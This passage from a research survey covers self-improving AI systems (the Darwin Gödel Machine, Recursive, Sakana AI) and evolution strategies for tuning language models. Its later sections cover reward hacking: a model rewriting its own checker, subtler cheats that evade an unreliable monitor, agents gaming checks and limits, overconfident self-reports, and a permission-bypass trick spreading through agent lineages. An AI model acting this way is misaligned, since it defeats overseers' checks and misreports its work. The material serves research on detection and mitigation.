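The last row shows the most striking result but is the least informative, because the test removed selection along with variety. Without the archive, the system had to continue from its latest version even when that version was worse. Comparing the full system with the version that always edits the highest-scoring agent is a fairer test of open-ended exploration. By that comparison, sometimes choosing weaker parents added about 10 points on SWE-bench. Self-editing added about 11, because an agent with better editing tools also makes better changes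 to itself. The gaps are probably not due to chance, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

The budgets were unequal, though. A full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas the versions without self-editing or the archive cost about $10,000 each. All ran for the same number of rounds, but nobody has shown how well the cheaper versions would have done with another $12,000. Much of the money went to scoring agents, since testing one on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

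The headline scores are also slightly inflated, because the search chose the best agent on the same tasks used for those scores. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes tasks the search had not used, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. The model that proposed improvements could also see the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues read the changes and found no answers copied into the code, but in a separate experiment on false claims about tool use, an agent did game its own checks.

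The agent evolved on SWE-bench remained useful with a different model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19 per cent, no more than it had with the older model. But with each of two Claude models, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent, so some of what it had found must have suited only o3-mini, the OpenAI model it had evolved with.

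The DGM could not change how it chose parents, and it did not change the model's weights, where most of an agent's ability lies. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for later work, mainly because of the computation it needs.

### Recursive's case for open-ended algorithms

Investors offered to pay for that computation in 2026. In April, *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) reported on a London company with about 20 staff. Its founders included Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, who had left Google DeepMind and had co-written Promptbreeder and Rainbow Teaming. Clune was also on the team. The company launched publicly in May as Recursive, with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The investors included Google's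 venture arm, Nvidia and AMD.

The company's launch statement argued that self-improving AI is the quickest way to superintelligence, and that it should improve itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". Rocktäschel added that knowledge now grows too fast for people to absorb, so the scientific method needs automating, starting with AI research. Socher put the argument as "AI is code, and AI can code" in the announcement of a later deal, published by Amazon (2026).

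The DGM is decent evidence for part of this argument, since its agents got better at improving themselves as they got better at coding. It does not support the rest, because writing code is only one step in making a stronger model, and the DGM's gains came from tools wrapped around a model that somebody else had trained. No experiment so far supports the word "endless". POET ran short of obstacle courses, and the DGM ran for 80 rounds.

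### What Recursive had shown by December 2026

Recursive had published no technical results at its launch. Its first appeared in June, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. They go a step beyond the DGM because the system altered the code that trains a model. In one test, the task was to train the best small language model possible with little computing power, and the system lowered the error by 2.8 per cent, from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text. In another, it had to train a model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and it cut the record by 2.8 per cent, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The third test was to make code for graphics processors run faster. *Recursive AI’s First Results*, on besthub.dev, reports that the system closed 18 per cent of the remaining performance gap. The same page reports attempts to cheat the scoring on all three tests, which Recursive tried to catch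 with stricter checks.

People had spent two years lowering the time for the speed record, and the system took off another 2.2 seconds. In its July announcement, Amazon says these results "outpaced years of community-driven optimization", but for the speed record that is true only in that the newest entry is the fastest. The results are still records on tests where skilled people compete, and in the small-model test the training time needed to reach the same loss fell by a factor of about 1.3.

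Nobody yet knows whether such gains carry over to large models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 unsupervised runs by 18 leading models on a related speed test, and expresses no strong confidence that methods found this way scale up or would be used in real training. It also shows that ordinary models can take on such tasks without a company's evolutionary system around them. It is therefore unclear how much of Recursive's records came from the open-ended algorithm and how much from the language models inside it.

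The company's largest result came in October. Flint is a free coding model with 40 billion weights, of which it uses 2.5 billion for each token, and it runs on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* ranks it first on three coding benchmarks among models of its type with fewer than 50 billion weights. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, presented it as mostly the work of machines. Recursive itself claims less, saying that a small team "of people and agents" built it in under four months and that its automated research system helped with nearly every part. Anyone can test the model's speed and coding ability, but it is much harder to check how much of the work people did, because benchmark scores don't measure that.

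Recursive has not yet demonstrated the compounding that gives the company its name. Socher said in July that the advantage of its system "will compound" as it runs. Demonstrating that would take a series of systems, each built by the last and each improving faster than the one before on the same budget. Recursive's three records and one model are single steps, not such a series. They were also expensive. Recursive's agreement with Amazon for cloud computing is worth $410 million over several years, nearly two-thirds of the money it had raised by its launch.

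Socher has also argued that people will stay in control. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying in December that "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the AI improves. He offered Flint's release as reassurance, since people can examine the model. Publishing a model lets outsiders study its behaviour but does not show them the process that produced it, which is where the risk he was addressing lies.

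### Sakana AI's bet on small budgets

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that co-developed the DGM, opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026 with nearly the opposite plan. The company argues that Japan cannot match the computing power of the largest American and Chinese companies, so its self-improving systems should learn from as few trials as possible and run on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". The lab plans to build models for use as agents, have them do AI research, and use the results to build better models.

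The company has more published work behind this than Recursive had at its launch. Besides the DGM and ShinkaEvolve, it cites an agent that came first in a programming contest with 804 human entrants, and an automated research system it described in *Nature* in March 2026. In *Digital Red Queen*, also from 2026, language models wrote programs that fought each other inside a simulated computer, and each round's winners became the next round's opponents.

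The evidence that these methods achieve more with fewer resources is mixed. ShinkaEvolve needs few samples, but so did the simple sampling methods that Gideoni and colleagues compared with it on the same budget. The $22,000 spent on the DGM improved an agent's tools, and changing a model's weights would cost far more per trial. None of the listed projects has yet produced a general-purpose model that built a better one, which is the laboratory's purpose.

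Sakana AI is more open than Recursive about what has gone wrong. It lists "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" and agents that found ways around the limits they were given, and calls these the central engineering problem of the field.

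## 2025 and 2026: evolution strategies applied to the weights of language models

Before 2025, researchers had used evolution strategies (ES) on networks with a few million weights at most, usually with 10,000 or more noisy copies per update. The error in an ES estimate grows with the number of weights, so using ES on a language model with billions of them seemed impractical. Groups that wanted to evolve language models first reduced the number of weights they had to change. One evolved only a model's last layer, which had 325 weights, and another evolved a small add-on with up to 1,600. A genetic algorithm that changed about 9.5 million weights did worse than ordinary gradient training.

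In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) tuned every weight of models with billions of parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per update. They first posted the result in September 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Most of them work at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company, and one, Risto Miikkulainen, co-invented NEAT.

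### Thirty copies of a language model

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. One round of training works like this:

1. The software picks 30 random seeds. Each seed generates one random number per weight, which the software multiplies by 0.001.
2. For each seed, it adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, runs the noisy model on 200 puzzles, and then subtracts the same noise. Apart from the model itself, this needs only enough extra memory for one layer.
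3. The noisy model always chooses its most probable next token, so any difference in score comes from the weights and not from luck in the wording.
4. The software normalises the 30 scores and makes the usual ES update.

Qiu and colleagues left out the refinements OpenAI had used in 2017, such as mirrored noise, to see what the basic method could do. After 500 rounds, or three million answers, they tested each model on 2,000 new puzzles. They gave the reinforcement learning (RL) methods the same number of answers to learn from.

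| Model | Weights (billions) | Before training (%) | Best RL method (%) | ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES won on all seven models with the same settings. For three of the five RL methods, Qiu and colleagues searched a small grid of settings for each model. But the other two, which gave the best RL result on six of the seven models, used the standard settings of a public software library. The table is therefore good evidence that ES needs little tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats well-tuned RL.

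The mathematics results were mixed. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on competition problems and compared it with three models that other groups had trained by RL. Across five tests, the best of three saved versions of the ES model averaged 48.3 per cent, compared with 49.6 for the best RL model, 45.1 and 40.8 for the other two, and 26.5 for the starting model before this training. Taking the best ES score on each test, ES led on one, tied on three and lost on one, but no single version achieved all of these results. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem school competition, one version got ten problems right and the other two got six. Qiu and colleagues also chose which versions to present by their scores on these same tests, which biases the comparison slightly in favour of ES.

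They also report that ES produced no reward hacking in a test that rewarded short answers, and that it made large gains on puzzles the starting models could hardly solve. ES raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent, though there was no RL run for comparison.

### EGGROLL and a model made of whole numbers

EGGROLL, the method whose row-and-column noise takes little compute, dates from November 2025. It let its designers, mostly at Oxford and the Mila institute in Quebec, test far larger populations. They used it to try pretraining a language model from scratch, which is much harder than fine-tuning.

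*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a six-layer model, designed to suit ES, that learned to predict text one character at a time. All its weights are eight-bit integers, and its only nonlinear step is that results too large for eight bits are cut off at the limit. An integer weight cannot change by a tiny amount, so backpropagation has no slope to work with. The paper reports runs with populations from 2 to 1,048,576, all on the same 16 passages of text per step. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and random guessing would score 8. A Transformer of similar dimensions, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58.

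The ES run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The baseline was also weak because it used plain gradient descent, while developers nearly always train Transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Both models predict text poorly by current standards. The small-model record that Recursive's system set in 2026 was 0.91 bits per byte, though on different text and under different rules. The experiment shows that ES can pretrain a language model that backpropagation could not train directly, but that doing so takes a great deal of compute. A population of 2 did far worse than the large ones, which suggests that the small populations used in fine-tuning are too small for pretraining.

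EGGROLL did better at fine-tuning. On a single GPU, it could test 1,024 noisy copies of a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV model at once, while GRPO had memory for only 64 answers. In the same time, EGGROLL reached 35 per cent on Countdown and GRPO 23 per cent. RWKV is a recurrent design that stores a fixed amount of information however long the text is, which leaves more memory for copies. On Qwen models, which are ordinary Transformers, EGGROLL performed only about as well as GRPO.

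### Why thirty copies can be enough

Dailey and colleagues, also at Cognizant, explained in November 2026 why 30 copies can work even though the noise in each update is about 15,000 times as large as the signal.

The signal is the part of the update along the gradient, and the noise is the part at right angles to it, as in the error calculation for ES. The difference here is that the software divides the scores by their spread, so the size of the signal no longer depends on how steep the reward is. If the reward changes in a straight line over the distance the noise covers, then with N copies, d weights and a step size α the two parts are:

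- signal: α
- noise: α × √((d − 1)/N)

Adding copies shrinks the noise and leaves the signal the same, and the noise does harm only where the reward curves downwards. If G is the length of the gradient and C is the sum of the curvature in every direction, the average gain from one update is roughly:

gain = αG − α²C/(2N)

Suppose αG is worth 1 point of accuracy and the curvature term would subtract 3 points with a single copy. An update with one copy then lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Thirty copies raise it by 0.9 points and 300 copies by 0.99, so ten times the computation adds only 0.09 points. Dailey and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-weight model that was learning a small Sudoku puzzle. They measured the gain from updating saved versions of the model with different population sizes. The gain rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 30.

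Thirty copies are enough only if C is modest, which fits the earlier suggestion that few directions matter when developers fine-tune a pretrained model.

### Every copy worse than its parent

Early in the Sudoku runs, many of the 30 copies scored higher than the model they came from. Partway through, none of them did, yet the model kept improving, which looks impossible for an evolutionary method. Dailey and colleagues saw the same thing on Countdown, in a second language model, and in a network with only 60,000 weights that classified handwritten digits.

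ES can work even when every copy scores below the parent, because the update doesn't use the parent's score. If the parent solves 60 per cent of the puzzles and three copies solve 54, 55 and 56 per cent, ES compares the copies with their average of 55. It adds some of the third copy's noise to the weights, subtracts some of the first copy's, and ignores the second's. In a space with billions of dimensions, random draws of noise all have almost exactly the same length, so every copy is about the same distance from the parent and loses about the same amount to curvature. The small differences that remain show which directions are better.

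With the settings in these runs, the update is about an eleventh as long as the noise that produced it. The drop in score from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update loses only about 1/120 as much. If each perturbed copy drops 5 points, the update drops about 0.04, which a small gain along the gradient easily outweighs.

Dailey and colleagues tried smaller noise, which would avoid the paradox. More of the copies beat the parent, but training made much less progress. Even slight changes to a model's weights make its score vary erratically, and with small noise this variation hides the difference between good and bad directions. The researchers also tried taking a short step towards the best of the 30 copies, which improved the model, but more slowly than when ES averaged all 30.

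In Dailey and colleagues' own derivation, the useful part of the update points along the gradient, so calling this a paradigm shift in optimisation, as they do, seems too strong. Zhang, Clune and Stanley had seen something similar in 2017, when estimates that barely correlated with the true gradient still trained a digit classifier. But the result does settle how ES works on language models once training is under way. It uses the ranking among variants that may all be bad, and makes little use of good variants as such.

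### Improvements near the pretrained weights

The early part of training, when many copies do beat the parent, has a different explanation. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a random change to all of a model's weights improves it. (Gan had worked on the Cognizant paper as an intern.) They made 1,000 randomly changed copies of each of several Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested the copies on reasoning tasks. Larger models had a larger share of copies that beat them, whether Gan and Isola counted every improvement or only those above a set margin.

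Most of the improved copies were specialists. When Gan and Isola tested 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry, the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and this too became more pronounced in larger models. They interpret this to mean that pretraining leaves a model as a compromise between many tasks, with better versions for each task nearby in weight space.

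RandOpt turns this into a training method with no updates. It makes several thousand noisy copies of the model, keeps the best 50 and decides each answer by a vote among them. With 200 GPUs, it took 3.2 minutes to bring a 7-billion-weight model to 70 per cent on Countdown. Across a range of tasks, it mostly matched or beat GRPO, ES and the older RL method PPO with the same amount of training computation.

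The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage, because its 50 copies of a model need 50 times the computation to answer a question, while the RL models answered only once. When the other methods could also vote over 50 answers, all three reached about 79 per cent on Countdown. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-weight model's score by 19.0 points through putting answers in the format the checker expected, and by 12.3 points through solving problems the model had previously got wrong. A large part of GRPO's gain on the same test also came from formatting, so comparisons of post-training methods in general call for the same caution.

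RandOpt failed on a very small language model and on models with no pretraining, and its gains levelled off as models and populations grew. Gan and Isola suspect that skills well beyond those of the starting model lie too far from its weights for random guessing to find. When ES succeeded in 2025 and 2026, gradient descent on trillions of tokens had already moved the weights to a place where good changes were common, so random search only needed to cover the area nearby.

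### Forgetting, and a stronger baseline

Researchers at Berkeley soon tested the Cognizant method independently. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared it with GRPO on four tasks and two small models. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. The two groups' Countdown results show where they disagree:

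| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues (%) | Abdi and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | ES | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | RL | 31.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | ES | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | RL | 14.9 | 37.6 |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report the highest accuracy during training and Qiu and colleagues report the accuracy at the end. But the two groups got nearly the same ES score on the Llama model, while the Berkeley group's RL score was more than twice the other group's. This suggests that ES's lead on Countdown depended heavily on how well RL was set up.

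Abdi and colleagues were more concerned about the abilities the models lost. While the Qwen model learned Countdown, they kept testing it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Its HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady under GRPO but fell throughout training under ES, ending about 10 per cent below its best level. ES had nearly finished learning Countdown after 200 rounds, so the later rounds damaged other abilities while barely improving Countdown.

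After 500 rounds, the ES model's weights had moved about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as the GRPO model's. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them. The signal-and-noise analysis predicts this, because most of each ES update is random movement. Random changes that don't hurt performance on Countdown can still hurt it on HellaSwag, and training did not use HellaSwag scores, which would have shown the damage.

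The analysis also suggests two ways to reduce forgetting. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger population would reduce the random drift, which shrinks with the square root of the population, so four times as many copies would halve it. Stopping at round 200 would also have avoided some of the loss. They measured forgetting with only one model and one test of older skills. Still, forgetting is the most serious practical objection to ES so far, because a developer who wants to improve one skill in a general-purpose assistant has to care about all the others.

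### More correct answers among many attempts

ES looks better when a model can make several attempts at each problem. Suppose one model always solves the same 60 problems out of 100, and another solves each of 90 problems half the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 45 on average. With eight attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, the first still scores 60 and the second almost 90. Researchers call the score with k attempts pass@k.

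RL tends to produce models of the first kind because it keeps raising the probability of answers that have already earned a reward. In August 2026, another Cognizant paper, *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared pass@k for ES and RL on Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, the two methods typically scored about the same with two attempts, and ES led by a growing margin with more. With many attempts, some RL models did worse than the same model before RL. The ES models never fell below their starting points. On harder mathematics, ES also beat other groups' released RL models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

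Search over code and proofs works this way, with a model making many attempts and an evaluator picking out the ones that succeed. A model trained by ES might therefore be a better source of variants for a system like AlphaEvolve, though the experiments covered only mathematics problems with known answers. The advantage hardly matters for a chatbot that gives one reply to each question.

### DART-ES against GRPO

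An ES update normally uses one number per copy, the average score over a batch of problems, which doesn't show which problems the copy solved. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), from a group based mainly at Xi'an Jiaotong University, tracks the share of noisy copies that solve each problem. The fewer copies that solve a problem, the more it counts in the score, so if two copies each solve 50 problems, the one that solved the harder problems scores higher. The method also brings back problems that a few copies have solved and drops those that no copy has solved for some time.

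| Method | Average accuracy on GSM8K over five models (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.74 |
| Standard ES | 72.07 |
| GRPO | 73.26 |
| DART-ES | 73.53 |

DART-ES beat standard ES on all five models. Its average lead over GRPO was fewer than four of the test's 1,319 problems, so the two are best treated as tied. On the five harder tests that Qiu and colleagues used, it averaged 49.2 per cent, slightly above standard ES and slightly below the best RL model.

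The savings in computing resources were clearer. Each training step took 15 to 50 per cent less time than with GRPO and needed 21 to 51 per cent less memory per GPU, because ES does not store the intermediate values that backpropagation needs. ES used less memory even than a version of GRPO that trains only a small set of added weights. Equal accuracy in less memory is a good reason for a university group with a few GPUs to choose ES. A company that already owns thousands of GPUs and a working RL system would gain less, and would also have to deal with forgetting.

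### Merging models, and use by frontier developers

Evolution can also act on a language model's weights without adding noise to them. Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one, as the K2 team did with the five models it had trained by RL. *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (Akiba et al., 2025) used an evolutionary search to choose how much each model contributes. If two models have 32 layers each and the search sets one proportion per layer, it has only 32 numbers to find. Such a search is closer to population based training than to ES on billions of weights.

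Frontier developers publish little about their post-training methods. Abdi and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the methods in use for language models were "exclusively gradient-based". The later ES experiments by Cognizant, MIT and the Xi'an group used openly available models with at most 32 billion weights, less than a tenth of the size of the largest K2-Horizon model. They do not show how ES would perform on a frontier model, where a drop of a few points in unrelated skills could outweigh the memory savings.

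## What developers can read from the training signal under each method

When a model picks up an unwanted habit, its developers have to find the cause and remove the habit without damaging the rest of the model. How well they can do this depends partly on the legibility of the training signal, meaning how far a person can tell from the signal and its records why the system changed. Legibility depends on whether developers can tell what training rewarded, which data or episode (one attempt at a task) caused a particular change, and what changed in the system.

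| Method | What did training reward? | Which data caused a change? | What changed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining by gradient | Predicting the next token of known text | Each passage has its own gradient, but tracing is rough | Billions of weights | Controlled tests on small models |
| RL post-training | Single answers, which people can read | Each answer has its own gradient, but tracing is unreliable | Billions of weights | One test with a planted habit |
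| ES on weights | The average score of a whole noisy copy | Seeds and scores can rebuild every update, but a copy's answers share the credit | Billions of weights | Inference from the update rule |
| Prompt evolution | Single answers, often with written feedback | The batch of tasks behind each edit is on record | Sentences | Tests in three environments |
| Code evolution | A program's score | The parent program and the prompt are on record | Lines of code | Interviews and a user study |

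Developers cannot read a billion weight changes directly. For pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and evolution strategies (ES), they need tools that connect the changes to data, and most of these tools require a gradient for each training example.

### Tracing a habit to its training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's prediction would change if its developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Retraining once per example would take far too much computation, so the estimate uses slopes:

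influence = gₚ · H⁻¹ · gₑ

Here gₑ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, gₚ is the gradient of the loss on the prediction, and H describes how the training loss curves in every direction. Ignoring H, if a network has two weights, with gₚ = (−4, −8) and gₑ = (−1, −2), multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding gives 4 + 16 = 20. The positive result means that a training step on this example also improves the prediction. For an example with gₑ = (3, −1), the result is −12 + 8 = −4, so a training step on it makes the prediction slightly worse.

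H has a row and a column for every weight, which is a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Koh and Liang adapted the method from statistics to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues first applied it to large language models in 2023. They found that the examples the method picked out tended to resemble the query more in surface features than in meaning.

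Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the right training examples. They trained one model on a full text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a grammatical construction or stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They did this to confirm that the sentences had taught the ability, and then checked whether influence functions would pick them out. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but many did not have the property itself. These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Elsewhere, a plain keyword search did better than influence functions. *From Reweighting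 to Rewriting* (2026) adds that influence estimates can match only weakly what happens when developers actually remove or reweight the examples.

Tracing a behavior to its source in the training data is harder in RL, where the model generates that data as it learns. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a habit with a known cause into a model with 1.5 billion weights. After a short supervised warm-up, the model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" because some early episodes earned a bonus for that answer. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the bonus episodes made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random episodes made no difference.

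The gradient methods seemed to find the responsible episodes at more than four times the rate of chance, but they were mostly detecting which training steps had changed the model. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the habit, did as well or better in two of three runs. When Nautiyal gave each episode its own gradient and corrected for how fluent the text was, the results varied from run to run, and even between two batches of text from the same model. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed the right way in all three runs, so tracing single tokens may work better than tracing whole episodes. This is one researcher's test on one small model, but it used a habit with a single, concentrated cause, which should be about the easiest kind to trace.

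Developers can therefore use gradients to estimate which episode caused a change, but these estimates are not yet dependable. Influence scores may be more useful for tasks that can tolerate mistakes. For instance, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses them to filter out RL episodes that reach a correct answer through reasoning that looks spurious.

### Steering the update from each episode

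Developers can also use gradients to control an update before it happens. Once GRPO has computed how far each answer scored above or below its group's average, the loss for a batch is a sum with one term per answer, so a developer can let different answers change different weights.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used gradient routing to deal with reward hacking when the monitor for it is unreliable. They added two sets of extra neurons to the model. Ordinary answers updated both sets, while answers that the monitor flagged updated only one, which they deleted after training.

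Ward and colleagues tested routing on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned both a solution and the code that checked it, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. The monitor caught only the crudest kind of rewriting. When they penalised flagged answers, the model gave up the crude cheat and learned a subtler one, which it used on about 26 per cent of puzzles. With routing, all cheating fell to nearly zero after some neurons were deleted, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Routing depended on a second, cheat-proof task to train the neurons that remained. Unlike the penalty, it never lets the monitor affect the score, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor.

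A third tool is a penalty on drift. During RL, developers often lower the reward when the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. They usually measure this drift with KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

### Tools that need only scores

A penalty on drift is easy to add to ES, since software can run a copy and the original, measure the KL divergence between them, and subtract it from the copy's score. ES may also need the penalty less. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, ES without a penalty reached a reward of 0.89 with a divergence of 0.27, while GRPO with a penalty reached 0.88 with a divergence of 1.38, though GRPO's runs varied a great deal. But low divergence on one kind of question does not rule out damage elsewhere, such as the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found.

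Influence functions can also be estimated from scores alone. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses random changes to the weights to estimate which direction would improve a model on a chosen set of questions, allowing for the curvature of the loss. It then shifts the weights slightly in that direction and measures how the loss on each training example changes. This saves memory, because backpropagation through a model with 13 billion weights needs more than 12 times as much as running it. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) moves the heavy computation into training, so each later query takes only two runs of the model. He and colleagues tested their method on choosing good fine-tuning data, which tolerates more error than tracing the source of an unsafe habit.

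Developers have less need for these substitutes because a network tuned by ES is usually still differentiable, so they can run backpropagation on it afterwards to study it. Networks without usable gradients, such as the integer model trained with EGGROLL, are exceptions.

No published method does with scores alone what Ward and colleagues do with gradient routing, but the arithmetic would allow one. A copy's score is an average over its answers, so the ES update also splits into one part per question if the software keeps every result, as DART-ES already does. A developer could leave flagged answers out of the scores that update the main weights and use them only to update a removable set. However, the noise in a whole ES update is already much larger than the useful part, and one question's share is at least as noisy. If a copy solves 120 puzzles honestly and cheats on five, it still earns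 credit for the 120, and the random changes to its weights, including whatever made it cheat, enter the update. That effect should average out over many rounds, but not within one.

### Replaying an ES run

ES leaves an unusually compact record of training. Because the seeds reproduce the noise exactly, a developer who keeps the starting model, the seeds and the scores can rebuild the model from any round without running it on any questions. In Qiu and colleagues' main experiment, 500 rounds of 30 copies produced 15,000 pairs of seeds and scores. At 16 bytes a pair, they take up about 240 kilobytes, whereas one saved copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes.

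This could help developers find out when a bad habit appeared. If the habit stayed once it appeared, they could search a 500-round run by testing the model from round 250, then from round 125 or 375, and halving the range each time until they found the round in about nine steps. RL developers can do the same only if they saved copies of the model or repeat the backward passes.

Finding the round doesn't explain it, though. The developer would see that copy 17 had scored well and that the update had added some of its noise, but the noise is billions of random numbers with no meaning of their own. Deleting copy 17 from the record wouldn't show what would have happened without it either, because every later score came from a model that included its contribution. To find out, the developer would have to rerun training from that round.

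When an unrelated skill gets worse during ES training, the cause may be random drift rather than any particular episode. Neither pretraining nor RL has this problem to the same degree. Nobody has measured how much of the change in an ES-trained model's behaviour comes from such drift. Its role is an inference from the signal-and-noise analysis and from the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed.

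### Reading evolved prompts

Evolved prompts do much better on all three questions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this directly by comparing GEPA with RL on a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights, in three environments with flawed rewards. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions and was rewarded for following a hint towards a wrong answer. The second rewarded it for agreeing with a user's delusional belief, but only if the user's history showed a trusting attitude to AI. In the third, the model had to link words into a chain and criticise its own links, and a grader gave it better marks when it left out the criticism.

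When training produced frequent hacking, Biddulph and Carroll had a second language model look for a description of the hack in the evolved prompt or in the reasoning that the RL-trained model wrote before answering. The prompts described the hack more consistently, and usually in detail. Developers can also edit the prompts. When a language model deleted the passages about hacking, the hacking became rarer and the score on the intended task rose.

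The experiments used simple hacks, which a model can carry out without writing down any reasoning, and written reasoning is least informative for such hacks. Most runs also explicitly instructed the optimiser to look for hacks, although prompts still did better in a check without that instruction. In two of the three environments, no evolved prompt matched RL's performance, so a developer who wanted legibility would have to accept a weaker system. A prompt is also unlikely to mention a bad habit the model already has, because the search has no need to add it. In rare cases, prompts caused hacking indirectly, in ways a reader could miss.

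Prompt evolution can also help explain a model trained by other means. When Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA the RL-trained model's answers and their scores, it wrote plain-English instructions that reproduced much of the learned behaviour. In the delusion environment, the prompts often included an instruction to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, which mirrored one of the grading criteria. The same method should work on a model tuned by ES, since it needs only answers and scores.

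### Programs with a family tree

Code evolution keeps even fuller records. The archive stores each program with its score, its parent, the edit that produced it and often the language model's stated reason for the edit. An engineer can trace a winning program back through its ancestors and see when each idea first appeared.

In practice, most people struggle to make sense of so many programs. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, asked eight engineers and researchers to explore a ShinkaEvolve run with just 50 programs. One complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Others had trouble finding the best programs or telling whether an edit had improved anything. A team member who knew the tool well had started pasting programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. Liang and colleagues then built an interface that summarises the strategy behind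 each program and lets users filter and compare them. In a study, 12 people understood a run better with this interface than with ShinkaEvolve's own display. AlphaEvolve produces thousands of programs, so people would have to rely on summaries written by language models, which can be wrong.

The models' stated reasons deserve particular suspicion, and the code, the edits and the measured scores are safer evidence. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) audited an evolutionary search in which language models tried to guess a hidden word and the game ranked every guess by how close it was. The models also had to predict their own success and explain each guess. One Qwen model gave its guesses an average 47.7 per cent chance of landing in the top 100, but only 10 per cent did. Across three model families, the models overstated their chances by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. Selection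 did not make the reports more accurate, which is unsurprising because it acted only on the guesses. Pan and colleagues also replayed 754 mutations, replacing the explanation inherited from the parent with an unrelated one, filler or nothing. The next guesses were no worse, so in this game at least, the explanations made a readable record of the search without influencing it.

Ancestry still matters when a bad change spreads. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that saves a trick for bypassing permissions as a reusable skill. Later agents use the skill, and developers then train a model on the agents' logs. Deleting the skill no longer removes the behaviour. They recommend reviewing each accepted update and each line of descent, as well as the finished system. They also cite work in which models passed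 on traits through generated data whose text gave no sign of them, so even a complete and readable record may not show every inherited trait.

### Training a model to know what it knows

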